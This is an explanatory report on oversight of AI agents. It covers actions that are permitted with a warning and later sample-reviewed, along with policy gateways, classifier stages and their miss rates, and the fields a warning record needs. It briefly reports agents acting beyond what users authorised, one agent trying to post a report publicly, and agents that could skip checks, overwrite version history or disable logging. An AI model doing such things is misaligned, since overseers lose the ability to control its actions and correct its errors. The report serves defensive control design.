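# Assurance sampling for AI actions permitted with a warning: records, follow-up reviews and sampling rates

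## What it means to permit an action with a warning

Some organisations let AI systems act on their behalf, for instance by issuing refunds or changing files, and run an automated check before each action. The simplest checks either allow an action or block it. Some can also permit an action with a warning, which means that the action goes ahead, the system records a warning about it, and a person may review it later. Assurance sampling means selecting permitted actions for review at known rates, to correct errors and estimate how many there are. The term is not an established one. The practice borrows from software policy engines (programs that test requests against written rules), statistical quality control, auditing and the monitoring of AI systems.

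### Agents, tool calls and policy checks

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Some definitions are narrower. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, calls the existing definitions nebulous and does not choose among them. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, among other things. The index excluded agents built for a single domain, such as a refund agent. The broader definition is enough for designing a control, because a system can cause harm as soon as it can change something outside the conversation.

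The language model inside an agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the values it needs, such as "issue store credit", an account number and an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request. Other software can inspect the request first, and the policy check is the automated test that runs at that point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and every tool. The gateway receives the proposed action, its value, its type and the origin of the instruction behind it, such as the person the agent works for or a document the agent retrieved. It records every decision, whether or not the action proceeds. The check applies to the action because permission to read data does not imply permission to act on it. For example, an agent may be allowed to open a customer's order but not to pay out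 money based on what it finds there.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the check, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without going through it. Only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. This matters for warnings as much as for refusals, because if the agent can skip the check, the count of warnings covers only the actions it submitted.

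The checks covered in this report have three possible results. A *cleared* action is one the check permits without a warning. A *warned* action is one it permits while recording a warning. A *held* action is one it refuses or one that waits for a person's approval.

Many three-way checks have no outcome that permits an action with a warning. In *Agentao* (2026), a description of software for running agents inside other programs, the outcomes are allow, prompt and deny, and both prompt and deny hold the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate, which sends a person every action that no rule has already allowed or denied. It notes that too many prompts cause "approval fatigue", where people click approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. An outcome between allowing and holding an action partly eases this problem.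 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one for medium-risk actions, where the user gets a notification that does not block the agent and has a short window (30 seconds in its example) to cancel.

Permitting an action with a warning lets reviewers choose which actions to examine. Someone must answer every approval request before the action can run, but a reviewer looking at actions that have already run can pick a few hundred out of thousands and examine them carefully. Warnings do not necessarily cure approval fatigue, because a reviewer can skim them as easily as approval prompts.

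### Hard and soft controls

A *hard control* is a rule whose violation stops the action or sends it for approval. A *soft control* is a rule whose violation leaves the action permitted but has a defined consequence, here a record and a possible review.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also uses the terms "hard" and "soft" in a table of example rules for a company's agents. The hard rules block the agent from reading credential files, require approval for emails to recipients outside a trusted list, and escalate payments above a threshold. One of the soft rules flags trades in high-risk securities for review, and another calls for review when the agent writes files outside the approved directories. In the underlying format, each rule has an identifier, the tool it applies to, its type (hard or soft), the evaluation method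 and the action that follows.

Whether a rule is hard in this scheme depends on what follows a violation, not on how the system detects one. The rule on destructive shell commands (typed instructions that could, say, wipe a disk) is hard even though a language model helps judge whether a command falls under it. A rule with an exact test, such as whether a file path lies inside a given folder, can still have a mild consequence.

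The framework's soft category is somewhat wider than the definition above. A soft rule produces an advisory or risk signal, which the system may combine with a contextual assessment before it allows the action or escalates it. If a person is asked first, the action counts as held, even though the rule is labelled soft. The term "warned" covers only actions that ran.

Cheng and colleagues state that they have not validated the framework in production or compared it empirically with alternatives, and they present their worked case, an email agent, only as an illustration. The table is decent evidence of how designers draw the distinction, but it doesn't show that soft rules catch errors. It also specifies no reviewer or deadline for "flag for review", the details that matter most for assurance sampling.

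### What turns a warning into a control

When a soft rule fires, the action still runs and the system adds a line to a log. If nobody has a duty to read the log, the rule changes nothing except the log.

An agent that sees the warning might behave better next time, but the warning then works like an instruction in the agent's prompt, which, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes, makes some actions less likely without preventing any of them. Logging warnings without following them up is useful for offline measurement that must not disturb what the agent does. *POLAR* (2026), a system that estimates whether an agent's action can be undone, includes an "advisory" setting for this purpose, which never blocks and only writes an audit entry. The lack of follow-up is an advantage for measurement but a defect in a control.

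Permitting an action with a warning differs from simply permitting it because the action leaves a lasting *warning record* and is subject to a defined *follow-up review*. The warning record states what was done, which rule raised the warning and on what evidence. The follow-up review examines the action after it has run, and has an owner, a deadline and a recorded result. Not every warned action has to be reviewed. For example, a reviewer could examine a random tenth of them within a week. A plan for the team to look at warnings when things are quiet is not a defined follow-up, because it has no deadline.

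Both requirements have precedents in designs for agent controls. Koch (2026) proposes in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that every control be defined with the evidence it will produce and the person or unit accountable for it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a policy decision consists of an outcome and a possibly empty set of obligations. A rule can therefore return "allow" with obligations that stay attached while the action runs. A warned action fits this pattern well because the same decision permits it and imposes obligations.

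The duty cannot be inferred from the names in use, so anyone assessing such a system has to ask what happens after the warning. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, uses "warn". Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, use "monitor" for reversible or compensable work that proceeds under observation. Koch lists "log-only" among the possible decisions, *POLAR* uses "advisory", and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) refers to post-execution review, elsewhere called "post-hoc review". These terms are not quite synonyms. "Log-only" and "advisory" imply only a record, while "post-execution review" refers to the follow-up but not the record.

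A British benefits case shows what can happen when warnings get too little follow-up. No AI agent was involved, but the structure is the same, because a payment continues while a warning waits in a queue for an official who may or may not look at it. Carer's Allowance is a weekly payment to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Carers who earn more than a set limit lose the whole week's payment, so overpayments grow fast. From autumn 2018, the Department for Work and Pensions received automatic alerts from tax data when a carer's earnings appeared to be over the limit. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that the department processed only about half of these alerts between 2020–21 and 2023–24. The system deleted an alert if nobody acted on it within 187 days, but each new alert for the same person restarted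 the 187-day period. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the system for more than five years.

The department had a financial reason for stopping at half, which was enough to meet its savings targets. For the rest, carers' debts kept growing while the department held data that could have prompted a warning to them. Under the preceding system, staff shortages meant that officials investigated an average of 380 out of 3,220 worthwhile cases a month between 2016 and 2018, or 12%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer’s Allowance* (2019). With enough staff, the department would have stopped the overpayments earlier for around two thirds of the carers who owed more than £2,500 because they had not correctly declared earnings. In the UK government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025), ministers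 accepted Sayce's recommendation to clear the backlog and process every alert, with a target completion time.

### Correcting errors and estimating them

An *error* is a permitted action that a careful reviewer with the full evidence would say should not have been permitted. A warning is only a reason to suspect an error. According to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024), officials investigated 50,000 alert cases in 2022–23, and 12,600 of them (25%) led the department to detect or prevent an overpayment. In many of the other cases nothing was wrong, because the carer had already reported the change or had expenses that brought the earnings back under the limit.

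Follow-up reviews serve two purposes, which require different ways of choosing what to review. The first is to correct individual errors. For this, reviewers should focus on actions where errors are most likely and would do the most harm, and review them within the *undo window*, the time during which an action can still be easily reversed. The second is to estimate the total number of errors, including those in actions nobody has reviewed. For this, the organisation has to select actions at random and know each action's probability of being selected.

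The alerts show what goes wrong when cases are selected only for the first purpose. The 50,000 cases investigated were 47% of those available, which implies that roughly 56,000 were not investigated. If 25% of those also contained overpayments, there would be about 14,000 more, but the way cases were selected gives no reason to assume the same rate. An algorithm had ranked the alerts to put the most productive first, so if it worked, the neglected ones should have contained overpayments less often. But it may not have worked. Sayce reports that when the department raised its processing rate to 76% in 2024–25, the share of cases in which it found an overpayment stayed about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm having picked the best ones. Investigating a random sample of a few hundred neglected alerts would have given a fair estimate years earlier. Without one, Sayce could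 say only that one in five working claimants had had an earnings-related overpayment detected between 2019 and 2024, and that the real figure could be considerably higher.

The system also generated alerts only for claimants whose cases an official had manually registered for them, so even reviewing every alert would have missed overpayments to other claimants. Similarly, no warning marks the errors among an agent's cleared actions, so reviewers can learn how common those errors are only by checking some of the cleared actions.

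The *sampling rate* is the share of a group of actions selected for follow-up review. A *stratum* is a group with its own sampling rate, such as all warned actions. The *inclusion probability* is the chance, fixed before selection, that a particular action is selected. In a simple random draw within a stratum, the inclusion probability equals the sampling rate, so if a tenth of warned actions are reviewed, each had a one-in-ten chance of selection. If reviewers pick the worst-looking cases by eye, the inclusion probabilities are unknown, and there is no sound way to use the reviewed actions to estimate anything about the rest.

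### An invented example: the refund agent

This example and its figures are invented. A retailer has an AI agent that answers complaints and issues refunds as store credit. A hard control sends unusually large credits to a member of staff. A soft control covers cases such as a customer reporting a parcel missing when the carrier's records show it was delivered. In these cases, the agent issues the credit and the system records a warning. The agent proposes 50,000 credits in a month.

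| Result of the check (invented figures) | Credits a month | True error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 47,500 | 0.4% | 190 |
| Warned | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Held | 500 | – | – |

The staff can see the second column but not the third or fourth, which the reviews are partly meant to find out. In this invented case, warned credits are 25 times as likely to be wrong as cleared ones, so the warnings are informative. But almost half of the errors are among the cleared credits, because there are so many more of them.

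The retailer can cancel a credit for 14 days (the undo window). Each error costs $80. Cancelling the credit saves $72 of that, and the remaining 10%, or $8, is lost, for example because some customers have already spent part of the credit. A review costs $5, and the staff can carry out 600 a month. Reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they review.

With no reviews, the 390 errors in this invented month cost the retailer $31,200. Reviewing all 49,500 permitted credits would cost $247,500, and the reviewers would still miss about 78 of the errors.

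## Which actions may go ahead with a warning

In the invented example, the agent issues 2,000 doubtful credits a month and staff check some of them afterwards. The retailer could instead hold all 2,000 until someone approves them. That would stop most of the 200 errors before they cost anything, but it would also delay the 1,800 correct credits and require staff to review all 2,000. The choice between warning and holding depends on how much of the damage a later correction can undo and how much harm the delay does.

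### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the previous state, for example by reverting a file to an earlier version. It is compensable if its effects remain but a further action can make up for them, as when an airline finds a new seat for a passenger whose booking it cancelled by mistake. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as with sending a confidential email to a stranger. An action's class can change over time. Issuing a store credit is reversible until the customer spends it, and after that the retailer can at best ask for the money back.

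Bhadane and colleagues use these three classes to decide how strictly a check should respond when an agent's assessment does not seem to follow from the recorded facts. An engineer, not the agent, records the class of each action in advance, and the class plays no part in detecting the problem. In one of their examples, an AI insurance agent finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. The system can detect that the summary conflicts with the record, but not whether the policy is a good risk. This conflict leads to "monitor" if the work is reversible and to "escalate" if it is irreversible, which means a reviewer has to decide first.

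The paper's summary table is a little less strict, and gives "monitor or escalate" for doubts about reversible or compensable work. A reversible action is therefore eligible to go ahead with a warning, but reversibility alone does not decide whether it should.

The other problems in the table get the same response whether or not anyone can undo the action. If evidence is missing, the system requires it. If the person or agent lacks authority, the case goes to someone who has it. If a rule is unclear, the system pauses the action, and if the action is prohibited, the system refuses it. This makes sense because a missing approval is a known defect, and a later review would reveal nothing new about it. A refund agent that exceeds its credit limit should be stopped even if the retailer could cancel the credit the next day. Where several rules apply, the system uses the strictest response, so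 an action that one rule permits with a warning is still held if another rule requires it.

The evidence for the rule is thin. Two of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, a company domain, so they may have a commercial interest in this kind of control. Their test replays 42 cases that they wrote themselves, using scripted proposals instead of a live agent, to see whether the system detects that an approval has become invalid before the action runs. The system identified all 15 such approvals, held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The number of proposals sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. The test doesn't show whether monitoring catches errors, or whether it is less of a burden than holding actions. In the compensated case, the action was valid when the system released it but became wrong before the outside effect was complete,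 so even a strict check before execution needs some way of putting things right afterwards.

### When a check has to come first

Koch treats reversibility as one of six criteria for deciding whether a control should act before execution.

| Criterion | Favours a check before execution | Favours review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Only prevention helps | People can assess the harm mainly after the event |
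| Available facts | The system can observe what it needs in advance | Important facts are missing or emerge later |
| Precision of the rule | The rule is exact | The rule needs interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | The system can log the outcome and who was responsible | The evidence is ambiguous |

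In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a rule that purchases above €5,000 need approval is a good candidate for a check before execution because the amount is known and the rule is exact. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is a poor candidate, and Koch instead handles it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

The criteria can conflict. An agent might be about to send a customer a letter that could be unfair. Deciding whether it is unfair takes judgement, but the letter can't be recalled once it is sent. Koch's default is to send ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person, which here means holding the letter. In the opposite case, an agent tries to refund the same order twice. The retailer could cancel the second refund, but an exact rule can block it immediately, so a warning would only create extra work.

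Warnings are most useful for reversible actions where the doubt needs judgement or where better evidence arrives later. The refund agent's credits for missing parcels are a good example. A parcel the carrier marked as delivered may turn up at a neighbour's house two days after the complaint, so a reviewer who looks at the credit the following week knows more than an approver could have known on the day.

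Koch proposed his criteria in a position paper and has not tested them on working systems. The criteria also have no weights, so they cannot settle cases where delay is harmful and the error is only partly reversible.

### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can help in those cases. Let p be the probability that an action permitted with a warning is an error, and L the loss from an uncorrected error. Let d be the chance that follow-up catches the error in time, and r the share of the loss that remains after reversal.

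If the organisation warns, an error causes a loss of rL if the organisation catches it and L if it doesn't. The expected loss per action is p[(1 − d)L + drL], which simplifies to pL[1 − d(1 − r)]. Reviewing a share s of warned actions at a cost of c each adds sc per action.

If it holds the action instead, it pays for one review every time. The reviewer misses a share m of the errors, which adds pmL. Each correct action has to wait, at a cost of h, which adds (1 − p)h. The two totals are:

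Cost of warning = pL[1 − d(1 − r)] + sc

Cost of holding = c + pmL + (1 − p)h

In the invented example, p is 0.1 for warned credits, L is $80, r is 0.1, c is $5 and m is 0.2. Suppose staff review 20% of warned credits within the undo window and recognise 80% of the errors they review, so d is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Warning then costs $8 × 0.856 + $1, or about $7.85 a credit. Holding costs $5 + $1.60 + 0.9h, so warning is cheaper once h exceeds about $1.39.

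If staff review every warned credit in time, d rises to 0.8, warning costs $7.24, and the break-even delay cost falls to about $0.71. Both options then involve one review per credit and the same missed errors, so the choice is only between losing $8 on each error the retailer reverses, an average of $0.64 per credit, and making the correct credits wait.

The next table shows how the break-even point changes when errors are larger or reversal recovers nothing. Warning is cheaper if delaying a correct action costs more than the amount shown.

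| Loss per error (invented) | Share left after reversal | Break-even delay cost, 20% reviewed | Break-even delay cost, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 10% | $1.39 | $0.71 |
| $80 | 100% | $2.67 | $7.11 |
| $800 | 10% | $53.87 | $7.11 |
| $800 | 100% | $66.67 | $71.11 |

When the retailer can reverse an $800 error, reviewing a fifth of the actions allowed with a warning leaves most of the loss in place, and holding is better unless a delay costs more than about $54. Reviewing all of them lowers that threshold to about $7. If reversal recovers nothing, extra reviews make warning less attractive because each costs $5, though they would still help the retailer estimate its error rate.

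The probability of an error also matters. If staff review 20% of warned credits and errors are $80 each, warning is cheaper than holding as long as fewer than about 7.6% of the credits are wrong, even when delay costs nothing. Holding the cleared credits, of which 0.4% are wrong in the example, would therefore waste money. Staff have to guess these error rates at first and revise them as reviews come in.

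Delaying a credit would cost the retailer more than $1.39 if one customer in five made contact again while waiting and each contact cost $10 to handle. The average cost would then be $2 per delayed credit (these figures are invented too). Holding credits would probably cost more than that, because the staff can carry out only 600 reviews a month. If 2,000 credits were held, 1,400 customers would still have no answer after the first month, and the queue would keep growing. Reviewing 20% of warned credits takes 400 reviews, which the staff can complete within a month.

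The formula leaves out correct credits that a reviewer refuses or cancels by mistake, and it assumes that reviewers are equally accurate before and after the action. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide for actions where a single error could ruin the business or break the law. A hard control is appropriate for these actions even if the average cost of warning looks lower.

### Why not have people approve everything first?

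People often don't examine approval requests carefully, which weakens the case for requiring human approval of every consequential action, even in an organisation that worries about errors and would accept the expense. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its "auto mode" replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each action.

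Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but this alone doesn't show carelessness because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

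The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total to 943. They also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

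Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also does not measure how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in those sessions. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on.

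Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between the users or their tasks could account for part of the gap. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

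These findings weaken the case for approving everything, but they don't show that follow-up reviews work. Auto mode blocks actions, and nobody in the experiment reviewed an action after it had run. Follow-up reviewers could skim too. Even the testers' early rate was only 17%, so a shorter queue would not be enough unless reviewers also had time and evidence for each case. Encouragingly, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People seem to engage more with a proposal they can evaluate as a whole, although some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than safety concerns.

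In the invented refund example, whether holding is worthwhile depends heavily on the quality of approval. At the testers' rate, staff would stop only 13.6% of wrong credits before release, and the errors they missed would cost $6.91 per held credit. Warning with careful review of 20% costs $7.85, so holding would be worthwhile only if the approval and the delay together cost less than about $0.94 a credit. A quick click might cost less than that, but the retailer would then be paying for a control that lets most errors through.

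### Where a warning band could lie in a working classifier

A policy check needs a way to tell doubtful actions from clearly acceptable or clearly bad ones. Figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same system, suggest where the doubtful actions might be.

Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without being checked by the classifier. Edits to files within the user's project also skip it, partly because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) lets people review them. In practice, these exemptions depend on whether an action can be reversed, although they produce no warning. The classifier does check shell commands, access to web pages, changes outside the project and most other actions that could do real damage.

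The classifier works in two stages. Stage one is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, stage two examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

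| Result | Benign actions | Overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by stage one | 91.5% | 6.6% |
| Flagged by stage one, then cleared by stage two | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 0.4% | 83% |

Anthropic reports that stage one blocks 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, while the whole pipeline blocks 0.4% and misses 17%. The middle row of the table shows the differences between these two sets of figures. It covers the actions on which the two stages disagreed, which are natural candidates for a warning.

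The disagreement appears to be informative, since on these figures the odds that an action in the middle row is overeager are about 18 times the odds for an action that stage one passed. The row also contains around three fifths of the overeager actions that the pipeline let through, so reviewers could find them there. The remaining two fifths passed both stages without any flag, so a review of warnings would miss them.

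This calculation combines separate datasets, one of which has only 52 cases. The 10.4 points of overeager actions correspond to about five of those cases, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Anthropic's test cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which may have left out subtler cases. Warning on 8.1% of 10,000 benign calls would produce 810 warnings, compared with 40 blocks, so an organisation would probably have to review only a sample of the warnings. When stage two clears an action, the action runs, and Anthropic does not describe recording a warning or having anyone review it.

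In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the shared history. A follow-up reviewer could settle many such doubts by asking the user, but by then the deletion would have happened. A flag from stage one should therefore produce a warning only if the action is reversible. If the action is irreversible, the same disagreement is a reason to hold it.

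### Hard stops and soft stops in medical prescribing

Hospitals have compared warnings with holds for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may raise an alert about a dangerous combination. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that prevents the action or lets it proceed only if a third party overrides the alert. A soft stop requires a response but lets the doctor go ahead, and a passive alert only appears on the screen.

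Requiring a response does not necessarily make an alert more effective. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a soft stop, which required a response, or a passive alert. Both warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common class of painkillers. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the soft stops (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial found no benefit from requiring a response.

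A nearly hard stop had a much larger effect in another trial by Strom, of alerts about prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, the university health system where he worked, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The trial's review board ended the study after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) classifies these delays as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome. Still, the delays show why h is hard to estimate. Most delays may last only a few minutes, while a few put a patient at risk, so an organisation that measures only typical delays will set h too low.

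It is also easy to leave h out. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that made doctors telephone the laboratory before they could repeat certain tests. Doctors overrode only 3% of these stops, and the hospital reported avoiding $183,586 in costs over two years. The paper notes that this figure did not account for the doctors' time on the telephone.

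Softer alerts can work when they are accurate. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about blood-thinning drugs, 83 of 243 alerts (34.2%) led the clinician to change the order. The researchers attribute the high response to user testing and to limiting the alerts to cases where experts agreed on the right prescription. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports two randomised trials in which prompts based on each patient's risk safely reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics.

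Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials and in 50 of the 56 other studies. The weaker designs therefore gave more favourable results, and most studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. Only three of the randomised trials reported what happened to patients.

A prescribing alert goes to the person who is about to act, who can dismiss it, whereas a warned action by an AI agent runs first and someone else examines it later. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well follow-up reviews work. They are more useful as evidence that holding an action can do harm, and that a warning may achieve very little if the only response to it is a click. Strom still accepts hard stops, but says in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use them "extremely judiciously". His example is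 prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin to a pregnant woman, which can cause birth defects that no later review could reverse.

### Where reversibility fails

An undo command may work and still leave the harm in place, most clearly when data has been disclosed. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt. Had the report gone online, someone could have deleted the page in seconds, but any copies others had already made would have remained. In the formula, r would be close to 1. Anthropic now includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation among the actions that the classifier should never approve.

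Other people may also rely on an action before anyone reviews it. If an agent enters a wrong price in a database, correcting the entry is easy, but customers may already have ordered at that price. Bhadane and colleagues similarly class an internal clearance check as reversible and the issuing of an insurance policy as irreversible, because the policy binds the insurer to someone outside the company. The refund agent's credits fall in between. A credit is harder to undo once the customer has used it to order a replacement than before they have noticed it, so r rises during the 14-day undo window, which is one reason to give each review a deadline.

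Some actions remove the means of reversing others. In-project edits are low-risk because version control keeps the old files, but an agent can remove that protection by overwriting the version history. Switching off logging has a similar effect because reviewers can no longer find out what the agent did. Anthropic's classifier blocks both actions by default. An engineer who classifies actions by their immediate effect might miss them, because neither causes a visible loss at the time.

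An agent can also look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result overall, as Koch notes. Suppose, in the invented example, that a dishonest customer reports a missing parcel every week and each time receives a credit that raises a warning. If staff review 20% of warned credits, each false claim has a 16% chance of being caught, so they catch one after about six claims on average. By then the undo window has closed for most of the earlier credits. A check on individual credits will keep allowing them, however accurate it is. The retailer also needs a hard control on the running total, so that any credit that takes an account above a set monthly amount waits for approval.

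## What the warning record must contain

A limit on an account's running total works only if the system has recorded every earlier credit. Follow-up review also needs records, because a person who examines a credit a week later relies on what the system stored when the rule fired.

### Telling the caller and keeping a record

When a request breaks a rule, Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* offers three responses. Deny refuses the request, Warn sends the caller a message, and Audit adds the failure to the request's log entry. An administrator can combine Warn with Audit, but not with Deny, because the caller would receive the same failure message twice.

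Warn alone alerts the caller to the problem but leaves no record of it in the log. Audit alone records the problem without alerting the caller, and only if logging is switched on. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the server logs no events until an administrator supplies a file specifying what to log.

Gatekeeper, an add-on that enforces rules in Kubernetes, uses the word "warn" more broadly. According to OPA Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations*, the "dryrun" setting lets a request through and lists the offending resource in the rule's status field. The "warn" setting does the same and also tells the caller about the violation immediately. The status field shows what an audit found at a particular time, so a resource created and deleted between audits may never appear there. Administrators must turn on a separate option to log every failure.

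The "warn" and "dryrun" settings are mainly for trying out rules. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching from "deny" to one of them when testing a new rule or upgrading a platform.

A system can warn the caller without keeping a record of the warning, or the reverse. This matters more for AI agents because the caller is usually the agent, so a message might make it reconsider, but staff would never see it. Issuing a store credit is also an event rather than a lasting resource that a later scan could find, so the system has to write the record when it checks the action.

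### The fields and an example

The table lists each field, the question it answers and its value for one warned credit of $80. The example is invented, and its inclusion probability assumes that staff review 20% of warned credits.

| Field | Question it answers | Value in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | Which decision is this? | W-20417; 3 March, 10:42:07 |
| Action and arguments | What did the agent do? | Issue store credit; account 58213; order 90766; $80.00 |
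| Agent and model version | Which system did it? | Refund agent 4.1; model version of 12 February |
| Rule and policy version | Why was there a warning? | "Reported missing, carrier shows delivered"; policy version 18 |
| Score and threshold | How close was the decision? | 0.62; warn from 0.50, hold from 0.90 |
| Evidence seen at the time | What did the check rely on? | Carrier status "delivered 1 March", read at 10:42:05; customer's message "My parcel never came"; no other credits in 12 months |
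| Reversibility class | Can anyone undo it? | Reversible until the customer spends the credit |
| End of the undo window | How long does a reviewer have? | 17 March, 10:42 |
| Result of the action | Did it take effect? | Credit issued at 10:42:08; transaction 771530 |
| Stratum | Which group does it belong to? | Warned credits |
| Inclusion probability | How likely was a review? | 0.20 |
| Selected for review | Will someone examine it? | Yes |

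Existing software stores much of the upper half. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the documentation of a widely used policy engine, lists a unique number for each decision, the policy revision, the input, the result, the requester and the time. It lists no dedicated fields for reversibility, the undo window or sampling, so an organisation would have to add them. The system has to store the inclusion probability before the draw, because a figure entered afterwards could be a guess.

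The rule field also needs to show whether the action violated the rule or the check itself produced an error. According to Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations*, the log identifies the policy and the exact expression that failed, but the same kind of entry can also appear when the expression produces an error. A reviewer who can't tell the two apart may look for a problem with a credit when the fault is in the rule.

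### Why the evidence must be a copy

Suppose that on 5 March the carrier corrects its records to show that the parcel went back to the depot. A reviewer who looks up the order on 10 March will see that the customer was telling the truth, and the warning will seem to have had no basis. The stored status shows that the warning was reasonable on 3 March. The reviewer needs the full evidence, including the correction, to judge whether the credit was an error, and the stored status to judge whether the rule worked properly with the information available to the check.

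Bhadane and colleagues call the stored inputs the *decision read set*. Each entry identifies a fact or rule that the check used, its observed value and the version that applied. The set also includes thresholds, earlier decisions, deadlines and the limits of the agent's authority. In one example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, and a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. Anyone who saw only the current file would conclude that the agent had exceeded its limit.

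The read set in their design is mainly there to stop the payment if any listed input changes, which cancels the permission and triggers a new check. But it is just as useful to a reviewer, who can run the rules again on the stored values without calling the language model. This shows whether the system followed its rules, but not whether the inputs were true. If software misreads an amount on a form, every rerun will repeat the mistake.

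In a small test by Bhadane and colleagues, storing only the inputs that the check used worked better than tracking the whole case. They wrote five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed an approval. Tracking the whole case led to 74 repeat checks and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while tracking only the inputs declared for the check did neither. However, the researchers declared those inputs themselves, and an engineer working on a live system could easily forget one.

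The policy version belongs in the record for the same reason as the evidence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that a policy change takes effect for all agents immediately, so a reviewer needs to know which version was in force. Open Policy Agent can also store the answers to outside lookups, such as a query to a carrier, but it drops them if they make the log entry too large to upload, so these answers could be missing from the cases with the most evidence.

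The record should also separate observations from the agent's own account. For example, "delivered 1 March" comes from the carrier, whereas "the customer seems genuine" is the agent's opinion. If the record contains only the opinion, the reviewer has nothing to check it against.

### Testing the record against five conditions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action.

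*Action recoverability* means that the auditor can tell what happened. The paper measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that the log keeps for each one. A log with "credit issued" 50,000 times and no amounts would score perfectly on coverage and very badly on detail. The $80 record does well on both because it includes the account, the order, the amount and the result.

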